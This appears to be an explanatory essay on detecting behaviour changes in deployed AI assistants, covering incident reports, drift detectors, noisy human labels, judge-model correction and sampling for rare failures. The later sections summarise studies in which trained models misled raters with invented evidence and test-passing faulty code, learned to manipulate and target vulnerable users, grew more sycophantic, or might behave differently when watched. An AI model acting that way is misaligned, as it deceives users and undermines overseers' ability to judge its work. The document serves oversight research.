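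An update can also improve one behaviour and make another worse. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to make its responses shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model from August. Its score on a test of mental health conversations fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score had the same standard error and the two scores were independent, the fall is 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

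OpenAI published these results, but its release note included no comparative figures for flattery, so outsiders can see some of what the update made worse but can't tell how much flattery it removed.

### What companies choose to report

These reports are a biased sample of faults. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure. In all three main cases, the company published its full account after users had complained in public and after it had withdrawn or fixed the faulty change. A company has little reason to write about a fault that its monitors catch before users notice, and it can't report a fault that hasn't been found. The published cases therefore can't show how often detectors succeed or how often behaviour changes unnoticed.

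Early notices can also make a problem seem milder than later reports do. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes a September 2025 notice that described the Sonnet 4 problem as affecting "a small percentage" of requests. The full report, eight days later, put the share affected at 16 percent of requests in the worst hour and 30 percent of Claude Code users. OpenAI gave even less explanation when it opened the incident *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on October 27, 2026, naming the affected parts of its API but no cause.

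Users sometimes doubt even a detailed account. Fortune (2026) quotes a post from a user who appreciated Anthropic's 2026 report but didn't trust it to be complete. InfoQ describes two complaints from Reddit. One was that Claude Code passes tasks to a cheaper model, Haiku, more often than users expect, which the report doesn't address. The other was that instructions to be brief remained in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn the change. Neither complaint proves the report wrong. The remaining instructions may have been different from those Anthropic withdrew, but outsiders would need dated copies of the full system prompt to check.

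A company may also change a model's behaviour on purpose without telling the people it affects. In June 2026, Anthropic limited how well its new model Claude Fable 5 could help with developing frontier language models. It disclosed the limits in a 319-page document about the model (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it soon reversed the policy of covert limits (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Because the limits applied only to certain requests, an outside monitor would probably have missed them unless its test prompts included work on frontier models.

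## Why the assumptions about labelled data fail for AI oversight

Detectors that monitor an error rate suit tasks such as spam filtering, where a user who finds a good email in the spam folder corrects the label within hours. Labels for an AI assistant's work are rarely this good. They may be late or wrong, the assistant can influence them, and the most serious failures may be too rare to measure reliably.

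### A correct label exists

DDM, EDDM, ADWIN, WATCH and risk tracking all require each answer to be labelled right or wrong. Unlike an arithmetic problem, a request for help with a wedding speech has many good answers, and careful people will disagree about which are good enough. The label is then one person's judgement, and its meaning depends on how that person understood the question.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, so hidden repeats won't reveal the difference. The choice of raters also affects the labels. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from the PluriHarms data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. A company that tightened its screening of raters could therefore see a large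 shift in its labels even though neither the assistant nor any rater had changed.

Experts also disagree about technical work. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field checked each of 40 data analyses by AI agents for major errors. Their agreement was weak, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average reviewer passed 69 percent of the analyses, but majority votes passed 78 percent. A company that switched from single reviewers to majority votes could raise its pass rate by nine percentage points for the same work.

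The company can partly fix this by asking narrower questions that have right answers, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a cited article exists. For qualities these questions leave out, such as tact, it can define the label as the result of a procedure, for example the majority verdict of five people from a fixed pool who follow fixed instructions. A detector can then test whether that verdict has changed, even if no correct answer exists, and the company can use anchor items to check whether the panel's judgements have drifted.

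### The label arrives soon

The same detectors can't react to an error until someone reports it. Reports take 30 to 180 days in fraud detection, according to Solozobov, and can take 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. An AI assistant's mistakes can stay hidden for as long. A security flaw in a program may do no harm until somebody attacks it, and bad tax advice may surface only in an audit.

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers a day and its error rate rises from 10 to 15 percent. The CUSUM in the earlier example needs about 400 labelled cases to detect this. The alarm comes within an hour if labels arrive immediately, but if they take 90 days, the assistant will have given 900,000 more answers before the alarm.

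Late labels also make recent performance look better than it is. If people report only a tenth of failures within a week, last week's responses will seem to have fewer failures than those from three months ago, even if the failure rate hasn't changed. The operator can avoid this by comparing responses at the same age, for example by counting only the failures that people report within seven days of each response.

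One way to reduce labelling is to request labels only when a label-free detector signals a possible change. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) describes a two-stage test that does this. The first stage tracks a classifier's uncertainty, measured as the distance between its probabilities and a fully confident answer. With two classes, this distance is 0.28 when the classifier is 80 percent sure and 0.57 when it is 60 percent sure. If the average distance rises by more than chance would explain, the second stage requests labels for equal numbers of cases before and after the possible change.

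The second stage trains a new classifier on the earlier cases and tests it on the later ones, then does the same in reverse. It compares the number of errors with the numbers from many random shuffles of the same cases. If the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged, the real order should give about as many errors as a random one. If it gives unusually many, the method confirms the change. Otherwise, it dismisses the alarm and starts again.

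On seven artificial datasets, the version that tracks uncertainty requested 13 to 35 percent of the labels, while DDM had all of them. Its alarms were still more precise than DDM's on all seven, but it was slightly worse than DDM at catching changes on three. On an eighth dataset, the correct answers changed while the inputs stayed the same. The method requested no labels and detected nothing, whereas DDM did very well. The second stage can only dismiss alarms from the first, so it can't find a change that the first stage misses.

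Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, avoid this problem by collecting a few labels all the time. Their detector, CDSeer, which they also tested on data from the telecommunications company Ericsson, works as follows:

1. Sort the latest 1,000 cases into clusters of similar cases.
2. Ask experts to label one case from each cluster, which comes to less than 1 percent of the data.
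3. Copy these labels to similar cases nearby.
4. Train a second model, the inspector, on the result.
5. Use the Page–Hinkley test to detect a rise in disagreement between the inspector and the deployed model.

Unlike the student in STUDD, the inspector learns from people's labels, so it can pick up a new rule even when the inputs look the same as before. Three of the test datasets had two changes each in the correct answers and none in the inputs:

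| Dataset | Page–Hinkley with all labels: correct alarms / changes detected | CDSeer with 0.6% of labels: correct alarms / changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ericsson router data | 100% / 50% | 71% / 100% |
| SEA | 100% / 100% | 62% / 80% |
| Sine | 100% / 50% | 48% / 80% |

CDSeer did well with so few labels, but 30–50% of its alarms were false. Some of the changes were also enormous, such as the first one in the Sine dataset, which reversed every correct answer. Labelling ten of every 1,000 cases would probably miss a policy change that affected one prompt in 1,000.

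CDSeer also assumes that similar cases have the same label. This is often untrue of prompts, since a dose that is safe for an adult can be dangerous for a child. For convenience, CDSeer lets experts swap a suggested case for an easier one in the same cluster, but if they avoid hard cases, the detector will miss failures on them.

An operator who uses alarms to decide when to collect labels should also audit a random sample of responses regardless of alarms. With 200 random responses a week, a CUSUM would take about two weeks to detect a rise in the error rate from 10 to 15 percent. That is slow, but the audit can detect a change in which answers are correct even when the prompts and responses stay the same.

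### The labeller is right

Every detector that uses human verdicts relies on people being able to recognise failures. People become less likely to recognise them as assistants take on expert-level work. Suppose reviewers never reject a good answer, and catch 80 percent of errors in routine work but only 30 percent in expert-level work. If 10 percent of routine answers are wrong, reviewers reject 8 percent of them. If 27 percent of expert-level answers are wrong, reviewers also reject about 8 percent. As users move from routine to expert-level requests, the approval rate could stay at about 92 percent while the error rate nearly triples.

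In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments. At those rates, if the true error rate rose from 10 to 20 percent, the share of responses that reviewers reject would rise only from 13.4 to 16.8 percent. By the sample-size formula used for the misrouting at Anthropic, detecting the rise would take about 660 labelled cases, compared with about 70 if reviewers made no mistakes.

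How convincing an answer looks can also affect reviewers' judgement. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI system's answer with citations and let them change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But when the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

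These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the cases with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, the difference is large, which suggests that reviewers could catch fewer errors after an update that made wrong answers look better supported.

The size of this effect depends on how one measures it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. Physicians in the dermatology study changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions, or 3 percent. These percentages look low because in most cases the AI was right or the person was already wrong. An auditor needs to know how often people go along with the AI when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated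 output, seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

Asking people to explain their verdicts is a weaker check than it seems. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and justify their choice. In 200 trials, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected. People failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps, and some praised the response they had just turned down. A sensible explanation is therefore poor evidence of a considered judgment, although the study doesn't show that people's first choices were wrong.

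Wrong labels may also have little effect on the figures a company watches. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in some comparisons, then trained reward models on the data. Swapping 10 percent of the comparisons lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. A formal test detected the damage by comparing several models with others trained on clean labels, but a company rarely has labels it knows are clean.

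An operator can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting known errors among the cases they review, as the *EduPanel* experiment did. If reviewers start to catch fewer of the planted errors, a stable approval rate is no longer reassuring. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, which is difficult if nobody can recognise the real ones. For a small sample, the operator can instead pay experts to solve each problem themselves before they see the assistant's answer. This takes much longer, but how convincing the assistant sounds can't affect the experts' first answers.

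### Correcting a judge model with a small audit

A judge model can score far more responses than people can, but its mistakes bias the result. Prediction-powered inference corrects this bias with a small random sample that people have also labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ_j (Ŷ_j − Y_j),

where p̂ is the share of responses that the judge flags, m is the number of audited responses, and Ŷ_j and Y_j are the judge's and the person's verdicts on audited response j (1 for a flag and 0 otherwise). The sum measures how much the judge over-flags or under-flags, and the formula subtracts this from the judge's overall rate.

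Suppose a judge flags 4 percent of 100,000 responses. People audit 1,000 other responses, chosen at random, and flag 55 of them, while the judge flags 40 of the same 1,000. The human rate is 1.5 percentage points higher than the judge's, so the corrected estimate is 4 + 1.5, or 5.5 percent.

The variance of the estimate is

p(1 − p)/n + (d − (θ − p)²)/m,

where n is the number of responses that only the judge scores, p is the judge's flag rate, θ is the true rate and d is the share of responses on which the judge and people disagree. If the judge misses 25 of the 55 failures in the audit and wrongly flags 10 good responses, d is 3.5 percent and the standard error is 0.59 percentage points. The audit alone would give the same 5.5 percent with a standard error of 0.72 points. The judge is therefore worth about 480 extra human labels.

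Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the audit, so running the judge on a million responses would hardly reduce it. If the judge disagreed with people on more than about 5.2 percent of responses, this estimate would be less precise than one that ignored the judge. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by giving less weight to a poor judge.

The correction can change a conclusion. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a hypothetical student who tests a feature that makes writing plainer. The judge prefers long responses and the feature shortens them, so the raw scores show no benefit. After the student labels 15 random outputs from each version without knowing which version produced them, the corrected comparison shows that the feature helps. The correction can work with a biased judge, but the audited sample has to be random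 and the human labels have to be good. If people can't recognise expert-level errors, the corrected estimate won't account for them either.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this correction with risk tracking. In its experiments, each time step had one correct label and 15 labels from a second model. The limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate the second model is. In a test on a small language model, the questions became harder at step 200, and the model's average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for risk tracking with correct labels alone.

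That shortens the delay by about an eighth. With GPT-4.1 as the second model and the reliance on it set automatically, the alarm came at about step 450, cutting the delay by about a third. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm by default, and a stricter limit would make both methods slower.

A judge's error rates can change when the system it judges changes, so it is risky to reuse last month's audit to save on human labels, which account for most of the cost. Suppose the old version of an agent succeeds on 60 percent of tasks, and the judge passes 80 percent of its successes and 30 percent of its failures. The judge then passes 60 percent of the agent's work overall. The new version also succeeds on 60 percent of tasks, but its failures look better, so the judge passes 40 percent of those failures. The overall pass rate rises to 64 percent, although the agent's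 success rate has not changed.

The usual way to correct a judge's pass rate with known error rates is to subtract the share of failures it passes, then divide by the difference between the shares of successes and failures it passes. With the old error rates, this gives (0.64 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30), or 68 percent, which doubles the false improvement from 4 points to 8. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) states the general rule that the error remaining after correction with old error rates is δ/J, where δ is the false change in the pass rate caused by the judge's new error rates (here 0.04) and J is the denominator above (0.50).

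Li measured this problem with 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 real software issues, using the software's own tests to decide which repairs worked. Reusing the old version's error rates increased the average error of the comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that reusing error rates from another model could make the better of two models look worse, with high apparent confidence.

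Auditing the current version is safer. But in Li's study, adding a judge to an audit of 80 tasks narrowed the margin of error for a comparison of two versions by only 5 percent, because the two versions tended to succeed on the same tasks. The operator still has to pay for new human labels in every period.

### The label does not depend on the system

Error detectors and risk tracking rely on the assumption that the system doesn't influence the labeller. But companies train AI assistants on people's approval, and this training can increase approval without improving the assistants' work.

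In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models on rewards that imitated human judgments. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. The training raised approval by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points for the answers and by 14.3 points for the programs, but barely improved correctness. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 41.0 percent of wrong answers before the training and 65.1 percent afterwards.

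The trained models gave selective or invented evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try. These models are now old, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors. The labellers' error rate changed because the model changed, so a monitor comparing the old and new approval rates would not be comparing measurements of the same thing.

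A fixed judge model has a similar problem. Li found that judges accepted more of the failed repairs from more capable coding agents. In a follow-up with eight agent configurations, the average rank correlation between capability and wrongly accepted repairs was 0.94. The study doesn't establish the cause, but stronger agents may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

Training can also amplify people's existing biases. Shapira and colleagues analysed this mathematically for sycophancy, in work that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise. As training begins to follow a learned reward, the share of responses that endorse the user's view changes in proportion to the covariance

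Cov(s, r) = p(1 − p)(r̄₁ − r̄₀).

Here s is 1 if a response endorses the user's view and 0 if it doesn't, and r is the learned reward. A fraction p of the original model's responses endorse the user's view, and r̄₁ and r̄₀ are the average rewards for responses that do and don't endorse it. The right-hand side is the standard form of the covariance for a yes-or-no trait. If endorsing responses receive higher rewards on average, training makes them more common.

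Suppose the original model endorses the user's view in 10 percent of responses, and raters prefer an endorsing response to any other 55 percent of the time. Training could in theory raise the share to 45 percent, by the calculation used earlier for stressed raters and with the same penalty, which would turn a slight preference among raters into a very noticeable habit in the model.

Raters who like agreement don't always cause training to increase flattery. If responses that agree with the user also tend to be vague, and raters dislike vagueness more than they like agreement, then agreeing earns a lower average reward and training reduces it. But when training does increase flattery, developers can't rely on the votes that caused the problem to detect it, as with the GPT-4o update.

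In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving normally with everyone else. Extra safety training and filtering by judge models helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation.

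Real users may be harder to manipulate than simulated ones, but manipulation that targets a few users would be difficult to detect from average approval. If it raised approval among 2 percent of users from 60 to 90 percent, overall approval would rise by only 0.6 percentage points, which would look like a small improvement.

In the experiments so far, the system exploits preferences that people already have. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) considers systems that change what people want. Its mathematical model treats a person's preferences as part of the situation that an AI system's actions can alter.

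Suppose a user at first rates frank answers 8 out of 10 and flattering ones 5. After a month of flattery, the user has grown to like it and rates flattering answers 9. A system that is always frank gets 8 each month. One that always flatters gets 5 in the first month and 9 in each later month, so its total is higher from the fifth month on. A system that maximises total ratings over a year would therefore flatter the user, even though the user originally preferred frank answers.

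If an AI's flattery changes what a user wants, it can be a failure by the user's original standards but a success by their later ones. Detecting the change doesn't settle which set of preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what it would mean for a system to serve someone whose preferences change, and each either permitted influence that people might not want or made the system too cautious. Making the system consider only short-term ratings reduces its incentive to change people's preferences, but only partly solves the problem.

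A detector can still help establish whether the system has changed people's taste. The operator can keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old version for several months, then have both groups rate the same anchor items. If users of the new version rate flattering responses higher, the difference probably comes from using it. To check quality, the operator can also recruit raters who don't use the assistant and keep their ratings out of training. These raters may still prefer flattery, so hidden tests of correctness are better where they exist.

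### Failures are common enough to count

Any test of an error rate needs a sample that contains some errors. Suppose the rate of a dangerous kind of response rises from 1 to 2 in 100,000. By the earlier sample-size formula, a single test would need about 800,000 labelled responses to detect the increase. That sample would contain about 16 dangerous responses, compared with about 8 at the old rate. If reading a response takes one minute, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need nearly seven years to read them all.

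The reviewers' mistakes would also hide the change. If they wrongly flagged one good response in 1,000, they would produce about 800 false flags and at most 16 true ones. A second, more careful review of the flagged responses can remove most of the false flags with little extra work, but it can't recover the failures that the first reviewers missed. Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve the problem either, because a random audit of 1,000 responses would have only a 1 or 2 percent chance of including even one failure.

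The most useful fix is targeted sampling, in which people read mainly the responses most likely to contain a failure. Suppose an automated filter selects 1 percent of responses, and these include 80 percent of the failures. If the overall failure rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000, the rate among the selected responses rises from 80 to 160 in 100,000. Detecting that rise takes about 10,000 labels instead of 800,000, though the filter has to scan a million responses to select the 10,000 that people label.

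But the selected responses aren't representative of the rest. If the system develops a new kind of failure that the filter can't recognise, the failure rate among selected responses won't change. The operator can also audit a random sample of unselected responses, but finding no failures in 10,000 of them rules out only rates above about 30 in 100,000 (with 95 percent confidence), which is 30 times the original rate of this failure.

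The operator also has to weight targeted samples to estimate the overall failure rate. If people read every selected response but only one in 99 of the others, each failure found among the others has to count 99 times. A single such failure would raise the estimated rate by nearly 10 in 100,000. The operator should therefore monitor the selected group as a separate series, keep the filter fixed, and investigate any failure outside the group.

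Both random and targeted samples also assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not it can tell that someone is checking.

### The case for ordinary monitoring

These difficulties could be an argument for relying on ordinary software monitoring and user reports. Logs already record crashes, delays and failed tool calls. In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, people noticed problems that the companies' main tests had missed. A small company may also get more from reading complaints promptly than from building a sequential test with labels it can't trust.

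User reports can work well even for rare failures, if the failures are obvious. Suppose a service gives 10 million responses a day and 1 in 100,000 deletes a user's file. If 5 percent of the affected users complain, the company receives about 35 reports a week, or about 70 if the failure becomes twice as common. The original weekly count would typically vary by only about 6 by chance, so the increase would be clear within a week, without anyone labelling 800,000 responses.

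This works because the user notices the failure, minds it and connects it with the assistant. Other failures don't meet these conditions:

| Failure | Would software logs reveal it? | Would users report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, delay or failed tool call | Yes | Often |
| Stray characters or the wrong language | Yes, if someone counts them | Often |
| Deleted files | Sometimes | Often |
| Subtle error in expert-level work | Rarely | Rarely, because few can recognise it |
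| Flattery | Not without a behaviour score | Some would, but others would approve |
| Help with a crime | Not without a behaviour score | No, because the user wanted it |
| Advice that causes harm months later | No | Late, if the user sees the connection |

Ordinary monitoring probably catches most failures, because everyday software faults are common and easy to see, but it catches a much smaller share of the failures AI oversight is meant to prevent. A company with a limited budget for human labels should spend little of it on the first three rows of the table, where logs and complaints already catch failures, and most of it on the other four.
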